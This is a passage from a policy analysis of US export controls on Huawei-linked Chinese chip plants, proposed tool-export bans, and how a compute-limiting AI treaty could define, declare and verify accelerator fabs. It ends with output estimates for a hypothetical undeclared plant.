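| D | City fund 100%; Huawei supplies the engineers, the recipes and most of the orders | 0% | No |

Based on public information, only Plant D resembles the Shenzhen plants. Even if Huawei made every important decision there, the test would still give a result of zero because it counts only shares.

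The test would cover plant D if the city fund, SZMII, were itself on the list. The 140 names in the December 2024 rule do not include SZMII, its subsidiary Shenchao, or the Shenzhen commission that owns SZMII. The Commerce Department kept adding names until October 2025, but a listing of Shenzhen's main industrial investor would have been big news, so SZMII is probably still not on the list.

Listing SZMII now might achieve little, since it may no longer control SwaySure and the city could move its other stakes to a new body. Listing the commission instead would restrict every company in which it owns at least 50%, including many that have nothing to do with chips.

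The rule would still be useful. PXW and SwaySure are listed, so any new company in which they held half the shares would face the same restrictions. The city could avoid this by setting up the new company as a sister company rather than a subsidiary, as it seems to have done with the existing plants.

Other American rules do not depend on who owns a plant. An exporter needs a licence for goods that it knows a Chinese plant will use to make advanced chips, even if the plant is not on the list. But a seller who believes that a plant makes 28 nm chips for cars does not have that knowledge, so a plant can evade this rule by lying about its products, much as it can evade ownership-based rules by hiding its owner.

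The Affiliates Rule is not in force. The department suspended it for a year in November 2025, during a trade truce with China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then extended the suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, without giving a reason. That is a few weeks after Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami, so Washington may want to keep the rule available for bargaining. If the department does nothing, the rule takes effect in January.

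### A year without new names

The United States appears not to have added any chip plant to the Entity List since October 2025. In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported no additions of any kind since that month, the longest gap in more than a decade. The committee of agencies that decides on listings had still approved more than 100 companies, but the Commerce Department had not published them. One source said at least 75 of them were Chinese firms in advanced chips, chipmaking tools or AI models. The approved companies included the memory maker CXMT. People familiar with the matter said Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had wanted to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

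The gap ended on 23 November 2026, when the department listed Megaspeed, a Singapore company it suspects could divert Nvidia chips. Freedom Bunker's *Megablacklisted* (2026), a weak source because it is a repost, suggests this was the first addition since 9 October 2025, which agrees with Reuters. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* places the six other firms listed that day in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. None of them is a chip plant. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, McGuire complained that the entries lacked the footnote that would extend the ban to foreign-made chips. The bureau replied that other rules already made such sales illegal.

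At least two plants in the Huawei group were probably still off the list at that point. McGuire's testimony of 20 November 2025 names "Jing Peng Hi-Tech" and "Dongguan Guangmao" under Huawei in an appendix of unlisted Chinese chip firms. The first is almost certainly Pengjin with its syllables reversed, which would also explain the abbreviation PJHT. The second fits the initials of DGGMT, the Dongguan site that Tsai and Li reported. There were no further additions until Megaspeed, so neither plant can have joined the list in between, although both may be among the approved names that nobody has published.

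According to McGuire, unlisted plants like these often stand across the street from listed ones, including SwaySure. That would make it easy to order machines for one building and install them in the other. He did not document a case of this happening.

McGuire's appendix also included Huali, which he said was developing a 7 nm process, four months before Reuters reported the same thing. This makes the rest of his list more credible. Washington later halted some tool shipments to Huali without listing the company. Such orders are quicker than listings, but foreign suppliers and banks may not hear about them.

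### Banning the machine instead of the buyer

McGuire thinks a list of names can never keep up, because China builds plants quickly, their corporate structures are complicated, and officials need evidence about each one. He wants Washington to control exports of chipmaking machines to all of China instead, so that the same machine would need the same licence regardless of who owns or runs the plant or what it claims to make.

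McGuire proposes a ban on tools that can process 300 mm wafers, the size that all advanced plants use. The ban would be very wide, since most plants at 90 nm or below also use these wafers. He sees that as an advantage because he also wants to slow China's growth in mature chips. Under his plan, Washington would suspend the exemption for each of the 33 allied countries until that country matched American controls, and would restrict foreign engineers who service controlled machines in China.

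Members of both parties in Congress introduced a narrower version, the MATCH Act, in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban immersion lithography machines from China outright and tighten the rules for everything else that goes to SMIC, CXMT, YMTC, Hua Hong and Huawei. It would automatically cover all their subsidiaries and affiliates, including any that Huawei set up later under another name. Allied governments would have 150 days to adopt similar controls before the United States imposed its own on their companies.

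This would work much better against the Huawei-linked plants than the Entity List does, but two details could weaken it. One is how "affiliate" is defined. A definition based on share ownership would miss plant D again, while one based on who operates a plant might cover it. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reported only that the bill looks at companies "and their affiliations".

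It is also unclear whether the final bill will still name Huawei. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, an analysis from June, lists the companies as SMIC, CXMT and YMTC, plus any Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. Under that version, PXW and Pengxinxu would be on the list only if somebody first showed that they were making advanced chips. The ban on immersion scanners would apply to them either way.

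The bill has also become milder. The version first introduced in the U.S. Congress sought a policy of denial from allies for anything sent to the covered plants, but by June an amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) sought only a presumption of denial. Lawmakers also dropped a ban on one type of etching machine. The last change, which Eastland reported for Bloomberg on 4 December in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, would let foreign toolmakers maintain restricted machines in China with American permission. Earlier drafts had forbidden such maintenance.

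By then the leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The bill will probably become law. If Trump signed it on 20 December and the final text kept the 150 days, allied governments would have until 19 May 2027, and Chinese buyers could use those months to order more machines.

### What the toolmakers and the Dutch reply

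Most of the resistance has come from the Netherlands, because ASML dominates the market for immersion scanners. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners, according to *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). It objects partly because it believes the Netherlands should decide on its own export licences. It also prefers to judge sales case by case and fears that a blanket ban would speed up China's efforts to build its own machines.

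China accounted for 33% of ASML's €32.7 billion revenue in 2025, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, which would be nearly €5 billion at 2025 levels. The softer final text should cost ASML less, but how much less depends on how many licences the Commerce Department grants. It may well grant many, since it spent a year avoiding new listings.

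The Dutch preference for case-by-case decisions has worked poorly from Washington's point of view. McGuire cites a congressional investigation of sales by ASML and Tokyo Electron, Japan's largest toolmaker, between 2022 and 2024. The two companies more than tripled their revenue from Chinese customers that American firms could not supply, while their total revenue from China grew by only 50 percent. American toolmakers have reason to complain, because some of the American controls moved sales to allies instead of preventing them.

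The worry about Chinese self-sufficiency is more serious. Chinese toolmakers had 14% of their home market in 2023, according to McGuire, and more recent reports put their share at about 35%. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but the share is clearly rising. Export controls are part of the cause because they give Chinese fabs a reason to try machines they would otherwise have rejected, though Beijing's push for self-sufficiency is older than most of the controls. A ban on all 300 mm tools would give Chinese suppliers most of the market at once. The MATCH Act seems better designed on this point because it concentrates on immersion scanners, where Chinese makers are still far behind and will find it hardest to catch up.

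### What the plants got, and what it got them

The controls have held back China as a whole. McGuire attributes China's failure to produce chips beyond 7 nm at scale mainly to the ban on extreme ultraviolet machines. He helped to write American technology controls, so he is not a neutral judge, but few people dispute this explanation. American toolmakers also sold less to restricted fabs in the three months after the December 2024 rules.

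The controls have worked less well against the hidden plants because the United States listed them late. Three of the plants, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, were among the top thirty customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024, according to the same congressional investigation. Nearly all of those sales came before the plants were listed, when American companies could still sell them many kinds of tools without a special licence. The plants probably already have the basic equipment they need.

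PXW, which Washington put on the Entity List two years earlier, is not among the named top customers. Its absence is not enough to conclude that early listing works, because SMIC's Beijing operation and YMTC are among them, and both companies had been on the Entity List for some or all of that time. PXW may have been a smaller buyer, or its sister plants may have bought more because PXW could not.

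The stockpiling went well beyond these plants. Chinese buyers bought 90 of ASML's immersion scanners in 2024, up from 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. That is more than three times the number of Chinese-made immersion scanners planned by the end of 2027. Nobody has published how many went to Huawei-linked plants. IO+ reports that CXMT and YMTC have enough lithography machines for three years of expansion, which would delay the effect of a ban on new sales.

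Foreign governments therefore still have the most influence over machines already in China through servicing. American engineers are no longer allowed to work at advanced Chinese fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron can still operate there, and McGuire says that allied firms have kept staff on site at Huawei facilities. He thinks China probably could not keep its immersion scanners running without ASML. IO+ estimates that yields would start to fall within 12 to 18 months. Neither gives evidence from a plant that has lost its service contract, and Chinese engineers would have a strong incentive to learn the work.

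Ending foreign servicing would also make any future compute cap harder to monitor. Service visits give the foreign makers some idea of how heavily customers use their machines, which sales records alone cannot show. That information would be lost once Chinese plants relied on their own mechanics.

SwaySure shows how hard it is to measure what a listing achieves. Its first line was long delayed, but the company had missed its early 2024 date for trial production months before Washington listed it, and it had good access to foreign tools throughout. The listing may have contributed to the later part of the delay, though the plant was evidently already in difficulty.

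Jinhua has been on the list the longest. McGuire says it nearly went out of business after 2018. It now makes memory in volume again and reportedly sells most of it to Huawei. The listing probably set Jinhua back several years, and it may also have left the company with few customers other than Huawei.

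## How could accelerator production be left out of a declaration?

The Entity List names companies, but an agreement on computing power would more likely describe a type of plant and leave each state to declare the ones it has. A state could omit a plant by lying, or honestly if the description was too narrow to cover it.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that can serve as a test case, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US group that wants governments to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. Their treaty, meant for a coalition led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and put nearly all AI chips under monitoring. They accept that governments lack the political will for this now. But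 even a much milder cap would need rules for chip plants, and Article VI of the draft sets out such rules.

### Article VI and its missing annex

Article VI provides for monitoring of plants "producing or potentially producing AI chips". The monitoring covers fabrication, testing, packaging and assembly, as well as HBM production. A plant must stop making AI chips if inspectors cannot track them. Scher and colleagues leave the definition of a covered plant to an annex they did not write.

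Whether a plant like PXW must be declared depends largely on what "potentially" means. No one has reported accelerator production at PXW, but a 28 nm line there could make 7 nm logic dies after a long conversion. Counting that as potential production would bring in every 28 nm plant in the world. Otherwise, the annex has to specify how close to production a plant must be, and governments would probably argue over each case.

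Article II of the draft defines advanced chips as those made at 28 nm or better, and treats AI chips as a subset of them. A 40 nm plant that made interposers for accelerators would therefore be monitored only if the annex counted interposers as "relevant hardware", a term that Scher and colleagues also leave the annex to define. In their notes, they suggest starting with HBM, logic dies, the later production steps and key inputs such as EUV machines. EUV machines would be a poor marker in China, where SMIC makes 7 nm chips without any.

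Article VI also does not require states to register their chip plants. Article V does require a register of larger groups of AI chips, which each state must give the treaty's technical body within 120 days and update at least every 90 days. Article VI also does not specify who decides whether a plant is covered. The technical body would be the natural choice, but the United States and China could each veto its decisions, so China could block a finding that SwaySure, for example, was a covered plant. A register of plants would put China's claims on record, where other states could check them.

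### Three definitions applied to the reported plants

The annex could define a covered plant by what it makes, by its process node or by the machines it contains. The table applies each of these tests to the Huawei-linked plants. The node test uses 28 nm, the draft's threshold for advanced chips, and the equipment test is whether a site has at least one immersion scanner.

| Plant | Makes logic dies or HBM for accelerators | Runs a 28 nm process or better | Has an immersion scanner |
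|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's plant, Guanlan | Inside, if it makes Ascend dies as reported | Inside | Inside |
| SiEn | Outside, unless its newer lines make accelerator dies | Inside | Inside |
| PXW | Outside | Inside only if it has a 28 nm line | Inside only if it has a 28 nm line |
| Pengxinxu | Outside | Inside, if its planned 28 nm line exists | Inside, if its planned 28 nm line exists |
| SwaySure | Outside | Inside once its 28 nm memory line runs | Probably inside |
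| Fujian Jinhua | Outside | Inside | Probably inside |
| Pengjin | Outside | Outside | Outside, unless it bought more than power chips need |
| SiCarrier site | Outside | Outside, unless it processes wafers for others | Unclear |

The product test leaves out nearly every plant in the group, and it relies on what the operator tells inspectors. A plant can also change its products without changing the building. SemiAnalysis reported that SMIC gave only a small share of its capacity to Ascend dies because phone processors made better business sense, and that this allocation could change quickly.

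Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because of their large HBM and specialised matrix-multiplying circuits, which is true of finished accelerators. An inspector in a logic fab would have to recognise the circuits on a bare die, because the HBM is added only at packaging.

The node test depends on a label that the plant chooses. CXMT's DRAM, with a half-pitch of 18 nm, fell under the American controls of 2022. A year later the United States changed how it calculated half-pitch, which put the same process just above the limit. *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a SemiAnalysis article by Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), reports that CXMT also renamed its node, from 17 or 18.5 nm to 19 nm. The article hints, without proof, that lobbying by American toolmakers led to the rule change.

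A state's node declaration can also start out true and become false two years later. For example, 28 nm would be only the starting node for the plant that Huawei and SwaySure are rumoured to be planning, according to DIGITIMES's *華為傳進軍DRAM製造 深圳蓋12吋晶圓廠挑戰記憶體三雄* (2026).

The equipment test is the strongest of the three because a scanner is large, has a serial number and a seller, and stays in place even if the plant changes its account of what it makes. The test would probably cover most of the group. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking machines in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, which would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some of that money must have gone to lithography machines.

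A test based on immersion scanners would miss the plants that stack HBM or package accelerators, since neither job needs a scanner. The annex would need separate lists of machines for those stages. Article II's definition of AI chip manufacturing equipment includes etching, testing and packaging tools, but a test based on the whole definition would cover almost every chip plant in the world. Even the scanner test would cover many plants that make phone, car and memory chips.

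Huali has reportedly prepared a 7 nm line at its Fab 6. A product test would have left the plant out until it began work on Biren's accelerator prototype. The 28 nm node test and the scanner test would have covered it years earlier. A node test set at 14 nm would have been no better than the product test.

The three tests also differ in when monitoring ends. Under Article VI, monitoring stops once a plant has switched to other work under the technical body's supervision. With a product test, a plant could switch from accelerators to car chips, leave the monitoring system and keep all its scanners. With an equipment test, inspectors would keep visiting until the scanners were gone.

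### Under-reported output

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) imagined an agreement that requires states to report their most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. He listed three ways a state could produce chips without reporting them: under-reporting the output of a declared plant, installing undeclared machines in a declared plant, or running an undeclared plant. Chips could also go missing after production, from a data centre, a lorry or a recycling site.

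Production matters most because later checks build on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) advises governments to locate chips at a known starting point, such as the fab, and monitor them from there.

A plant could under-report its accelerator output by understating its yield, the share of dies that work, even if inspectors counted every wafer and machine. In a hypothetical example, a plant processes 1,000 wafers with about 90 accelerator dies on each, or 90,000 dies in all. If it declares a yield of 20% when the true yield is 40%, it reports 18,000 good dies but makes 36,000.

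Article V of the draft treaty partly addresses this by treating defective AI chips as working ones until the technical body has certified their destruction. Read literally, the article would cover dies that fail their first test at the fab. In the example, the plant would have to present 72,000 rejects for destruction but would have only 54,000 real ones. However, inspectors would have to supervise the destruction of scrap at every covered plant, and the article was probably written for worn-out data centre chips.

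No documented case closely resembles this route. Chipmakers treat yields as trade secrets, and outside analysts have said little more about SMIC's 7 nm yields than that they are weak. If SMIC declared a 20% yield, few people outside the company could tell whether the figure was accurate.

### Undeclared machines and the wafer bridge

The best-known parallel for undeclared machines is at SMIC. Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that a wafer bridge, an automated overhead track, connects two of the company's fabs. One is on the Entity List and works on advanced logic for AI chips. The other could import many foreign machines because it officially runs only older processes. The two operate as a single fab, but American rules treated them as separate. A machine that SMIC bought legally for the older line could process wafers from the advanced line without leaving its building.

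The mechanism is very close to Baker's route, since machines that the authorities believe are doing one job would be adding to restricted output in the building next door. The evidence is weaker. Patel and colleagues infer from the layout that the buildings share machines. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the track across the bridge could also carry wafers for work that breaks no rule. The machines were not secret either, since American officials knew of both buildings and the sellers had records of what they delivered.

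A treaty could deal with a bridge by counting connected buildings as one plant. The draft already counts chips as a single cluster if they are in the same place or linked by a fast enough network, and an annex could use similar wording for fabs. That wording would not cover neighboring buildings that are not connected. Patel and colleagues reported that Pengjin was building its cleanroom across the street from PXW, and that Pengxinxu had a new fab next to one of SMIC's. They also described a simpler trick, in which a supplier delivers tools to a warehouse and the buyer later moves them into a fab of its choice.

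The Applied Materials case is a looser parallel, but the evidence for it is much firmer. The company committed 56 violations between November 2020 and July 2022 by shipping about $126 million worth of machines to SMIC and its subsidiaries without the required licences, according to Mondaq's *Export Enforcement Update*. It partly built the machines in Massachusetts, finished them in South Korea, and reasoned that they were then no longer American. The Commerce Department rejected this argument and announced a penalty of about $252 million in February 2026.

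The machines therefore reached a company under export restrictions without government approval, and the public settlement came three and a half years after the last shipment. But Applied Materials kept records and relied on a legal theory, whereas a state hiding machines from a treaty would want no records. The case mainly shows that export licences are an unreliable guide to what a Chinese plant contains, and that the seller's delivery records would be a better source.

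### Missing plants and false descriptions

No known case really matches a completely undeclared plant. The closest are Hua Hong's plant 8a, which does not appear on the company's website, and Huawei's own site in Guanlan. Neither company was required to declare its site, and reporters or officials found out about both. Only sites that have been discovered could be listed here, so the lack of a closer match is weak evidence about how common hidden plants are.

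False descriptions of a plant's products have been more successful. Patel and colleagues point out that a logic fab that claimed to make mature chips could import almost any advanced tool except EUV scanners and a few others on a control list, and that brief public statements of compliance were enough to give suppliers legal cover. Huali's reported 7 nm work at Fab 6 is fairly similar to a plant being mislabelled under a treaty, because a treaty declaration would also begin with an operator's statement like the one on Huali's website. In Huali's case, though, nobody had the right to inspect the plant.

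Most of the Huawei-linked plants are a weaker match, because the alleged secret is Huawei's role, not what the plants make. SiCarrier's site would be the exception if it processes wafers as well as making tools.

### The dies TSMC made for Sophgo

The last route is to order the chips through another company. American officials say Huawei has already obtained a very large number of accelerator dies this way. In 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC, which American rules had barred from supplying Huawei since 2020 (Reuters, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, in Claims Journal, 2025). The die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to the cryptocurrency-machine maker Bitmain.

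TSMC stopped shipments to Sophgo. Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC halted shipments to at least two customers that October because it suspected them of getting around the Huawei rules. The United States blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, Verdict reported. By April the Commerce Department was investigating TSMC, which The Japan Times (2025) said could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. Sophgo denies involvement. It says it has no direct business with Huawei, and it sent TSMC a report on its internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*.

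Later estimates of the quantity were much larger. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues wrote of "thousands" of wafers and thought the volume low compared with SMIC's production of the same chip. A few months later, CSIS reported that government officials had told it Huawei had more than 2 million dies (Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*). Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, counted nearly 3 million chips that matched the Sophgo design, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. The two figures need not conflict, because Heim's covers what TSMC made and the officials' covers what Huawei has.

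At about 90 dies to a wafer, 2 million dies would take at least 22,000 wafers, more than "thousands" suggests. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend accelerators in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910C contains two dies. If all the others contained one, the two years together required just under 2 million dies, so the TSMC stock could have supplied nearly every Ascend that Huawei shipped. It probably didn't, because SMIC was making dies too, but the stock lasted. In October 2025, a year after TSMC stopped deliveries, TechInsights still found TSMC dies in several samples of the 910C, together with older HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix (Bloomberg Government, *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips*, 2025).

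If Sophgo was a front company, this is close to a textbook case of evading export controls. It only partly shows how chips could escape a compute cap, because TSMC would be a declared plant in any treaty that included Taiwan, and its production figures would include the dies regardless of who ordered them. The false customer would matter only if it also misdescribed the chip, for example as a video processor, and the inspectors accepted the description.

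TSMC seems to have accepted one, which is worrying because it had the complete design and could have compared it with Huawei's original Ascend 910, which it had manufactured a few years earlier. Perhaps nobody made the comparison, since TSMC had no strong legal reason to do so at the time. Inspectors would have more reason to look but would know much less about chips than TSMC does.

Instead of relying on descriptions, inspectors could verify that fabs make only authorised designs, as Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) suggest in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*. Sophgo's die would then have needed approval before production, whatever its stated purpose. Barnett and colleagues rate such inspections as needing significant effort before they could be used, and chip designers would resist handing over their designs.

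### Does it matter who owns the plant?

Under the draft treaty, states promise to keep chip clusters "within their jurisdiction" in declared facilities and must not allow anyone on their territory to carry out a banned training run. If a treaty article on chip plants followed the same pattern, China would have to declare PXW whether it belonged to Huawei, SZMII or an owner no one could identify, so the confusion over SZMII's shares would not excuse an omission.

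Ownership would still matter when equipment moves. Article VI requires the United States and China to agree before anyone sells or transfers AI chipmaking equipment, even within one country. If PXW and Pengjin are separate companies, moving a scanner across the street from one to the other would probably count as a transfer and need approval. If both secretly belong to Huawei, Huawei could treat the move as internal and not seek approval. The drafters could avoid the problem by requiring approval whenever a machine leaves its declared address.

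Opaque ownership also gives a state an excuse. If inspectors found accelerators at an undeclared plant in Shenzhen, Beijing could say that a city investor or a rogue company had deceived it too. That could be true, since Shenzhen has its own reasons to protect a plant it has paid for. Baker expects that inspectors could trace a violation to a facility, its owner and its host state, but outsiders have failed to identify the owners of these plants. The host state would be easy to name, which is another argument for putting the duty on it.

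### A duty on firms or on the state

The alternative is to hold companies responsible for what they produce, as the United States increasingly does. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required foreign foundries to check their customers. According to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), a foundry must presume that a logic chip is a controlled AI chip if it uses a 16 or 14 nm process or better and has enough transistors, unless an approved designer vouches for it. A designer with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China cannot overturn the presumption without special authorisation.

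The presumption would have caught the Sophgo order without anyone having to prove a link to Huawei, because Sophgo is Chinese. But it also covers phone processors and chips for self-driving cars, and TSMC has reportedly put several shipments on hold, some to designers outside China, while it checks them.

Firms are also better targets for punishment than states, but American penalties work because the firms depend on American technology or the American market. The Commerce Department could fine Applied Materials, and in 2023 it imposed a $300 million penalty on the disk-drive maker Seagate for supplying Huawei. PXW and SwaySure are already on the Entity List and have little more to lose. Only Chinese officials could enforce a treaty duty on Chinese plants, so foreign governments would be relying on Beijing however the treaty was worded.

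Requiring the state to declare every site above an equipment threshold would make a violation simple to prove. If inspectors found one working immersion scanner at an address missing from China's list, that would be a breach, regardless of who owned the building, which node it ran or what was on the wafers. There is precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which states have declared 97 production facilities.

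The threshold for declaring a site would have to be low. If it were five scanners, a state could put four in each of several buildings and declare none. If it were one, the list would include research laboratories and toolmakers' test lines, as well as American and European plants that make chips for weapons. The governments of those plants' countries would not want Chinese inspectors there. The draft treaty allows less intrusive checks at sensitive data centres, and a similar arrangement for plants might be acceptable, but China could then claim the same treatment. A plant that Beijing described as military would be on the list, with its address and its scanners, but inspectors might never see what it made.

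## How large would a hidden plant have to be to matter?

A plant with only a few immersion scanners could make several hundred thousand AI accelerators a year if it had enough memory for them. A treaty requiring states to declare every site with an immersion scanner would be strict, but a much looser rule could miss a lot of production.

The calculations below are for a plant that processes 3,000 wafers a month. This is one reading of the "few thousand" that Reuters reported Huali planned for its first 7 nm line, so at least one Chinese chipmaker seems to consider it a sensible starting size. It is about 5% of the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to reach at 7 nm and below in 2026.

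### From wafers to accelerators

The yearly output of a plant follows from six numbers:

accelerators per year = 12 × wafers per month × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield ÷ dies per accelerator

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator in 2025, is the best test case because outsiders have taken it apart. It joins two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power.

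A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 mm², enough for 106 such dies if nothing went to waste. But the dies are rectangular and the wafer is round, so the plant loses the incomplete dies at the edge. A standard approximation subtracts them:

dies per wafer = π × d² ÷ (4 × S) − π × d ÷ √(2 × S)

Here d is the diameter of the wafer and S is the area of the die. For the 910C the answer is about 80. (The figure of 90 for the Sophgo wafers allowed for less waste at the edge.)

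The die yield is much harder to pin down, because SMIC doesn't publish it. A yield of 40% is an assumption, and the two available checks on it give different results. Epoch AI supposes that 70% of Huawei's Kirin phone processors work, at 137 mm² each. With the same density of defects, only about 18% of 665 mm² dies would work. SemiAnalysis is more optimistic, and thinks SMIC could make "tens of millions" of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. At 60,000 wafers a month, SMIC would have about 58 million candidate dies a year, so even 20 million good ones would mean a yield of 35%. Allowing for faulty dies that still partly work, 40% is plausible for an experienced plant but optimistic for a new one.

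For packaging, Epoch AI assumes that 80% of 910Cs survive. The table shows what 3,000 wafers a month would produce on these assumptions.

| Die yield | Good dies a year | Accelerators before packaging losses | Finished accelerators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 576,000 | 288,000 | 230,000 |
| 40% | 1,152,000 | 576,000 | 461,000 |
| 60% | 1,728,000 | 864,000 | 691,000 |

At a 40% yield, a plant would make about 154,000 finished accelerators a year for every thousand wafers of monthly capacity. A plant with a capacity of 20,000 wafers a month would therefore make about three million a year.

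### What the output is worth in H100s

Accelerators differ a lot in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number for Nvidia's H100. The 910C doesn't natively support the 8-bit format Epoch AI uses, so for this chip the group compares 16-bit operations.

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. About 1.07 million of them would be Ascend 950s, each equal to roughly half an H100, for a total of 540,000 H100-equivalents. The other 430,000 chips would be 910Cs. They must supply the remaining 340,000 H100-equivalents, so each 910C equals about 0.8 of an H100.

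At a 40% yield, the plant would make about 369,000 H100-equivalents a year. That is 42% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's entire output in 2026, though the plant would have only 5% of SMIC's advanced capacity. The percentages differ because SMIC also makes phone processors and other firms' AI chips, and because Huawei's output depends on memory as well as logic.

Other production figures lead to a similar conclusion. In 2025, Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million Ascend dies in 2026, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). The plant would make 1.15 million. According to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, Cambricon, Huawei's best-known domestic rival, was aiming for 500,000 accelerators that year, slightly more than the plant would finish.

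Smaller dies would improve the result further. The Ascend 950 has two dies of about 400 mm², and Epoch AI thinks Huawei probably shrank them to get a better yield from SMIC. About 143 of these dies fit on a wafer, and 58% of them would work at the defect density that gives a 40% yield on the larger die. The plant could then produce about 1.2 million accelerators a year, equivalent to 600,000 H100s. A plant with lower yields would gain even more. But the 950 uses SMIC's newest process, which a plant new to 7 nm might not be able to copy.

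All of these conversions use peak speeds. Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI says DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Ascends even with Huawei's engineers on site. A government that planned to train models in secret would have to expect less computing power from its chips than these conversions imply, perhaps much less.

### Compared with the world's stock

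In *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI computing power at 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026. One year's output from the plant would add 1.8% to that.

The plant's share would be smaller today because the stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to make another 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. If everyone kept building at that rate, the share of a hidden plant this size would stay small. Under a cap, the rest of the world would build more slowly or stop, and the plant's share would grow each year.

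It is also small compared with the errors in the count. Epoch AI's ranges for individual chips mostly extend a factor of about 1.5 above and below the central estimate. The count covers only chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, so it leaves out Cambricon. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch AI attributed 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to particular companies. Of the rest, 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller firms or unknown owners.

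SMIC's capacity is just as uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* describes a Chinese goal of increasing 7 and 5 nm capacity fivefold to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 by the end of 2025 and called that conservative. The two sources may be counting different things, but the gap between their figures is eight times the plant's capacity.

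The amount looks larger next to what individual AI companies use. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, roughly a year of the plant's output, and 1.74 million a year later. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers in the study, had 615,000. A year of the plant's output would also provide more than four times the computing power of the 160,000 Ascend 950DTs that DeepSeek plans to install at a site in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*.

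### How few chips a banned training run needs

A cap on training runs sets a more direct standard. The plant matters if its chips could complete a run above the limit.

An H100 can do at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The table assumes that a training run achieves a third of that, a more cautious figure than the round 10^15 in the earlier ledger example, and that the state is willing to wait 90 days. It shows how many chips the run would take and how many wafers the plant would need to make them at a 40% die yield.

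| Size of run (operations) | H100-equivalents | Ascend 910Cs | Wafers | Share of the plant's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 390 | 490 | 38 | Under half a day |
| 10^25 | 3,900 | 4,900 | 380 | 4 days |
| 10^26 | 39,000 | 49,000 | 3,800 | 5 to 6 weeks |
| 10^27 | 390,000 | 490,000 | 38,000 | 13 months |

The first row is the limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The largest runs of 2024 fell between the second and third rows. Under a limit of 10^24 or 10^25, a research line that processed a few hundred good wafers would be enough, so plant size matters little. A state would need a plant of this size for a year or more only at a limit of around 10^27.

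Scher and Thiergart warn that a state could also split a large training run among several sites with about 5,000 chips each. Exchanging data between sites would slow the training, possibly more for Ascends than for Nvidia chips. But even if the state needed three times as many chips, a 10^25 FLOP run would require less than two weeks of chip production.

Such a run matters less if the state's rivals are training much larger models, as they are now. It would matter if they had all agreed to stop at 10^24 and only one had kept going.

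### Scanners, floor space, power and staff

The number of scanners that the plant needs follows from how often each wafer passes through one:

immersion scanners = wafers per month × immersion exposures per wafer ÷ exposures per scanner per month

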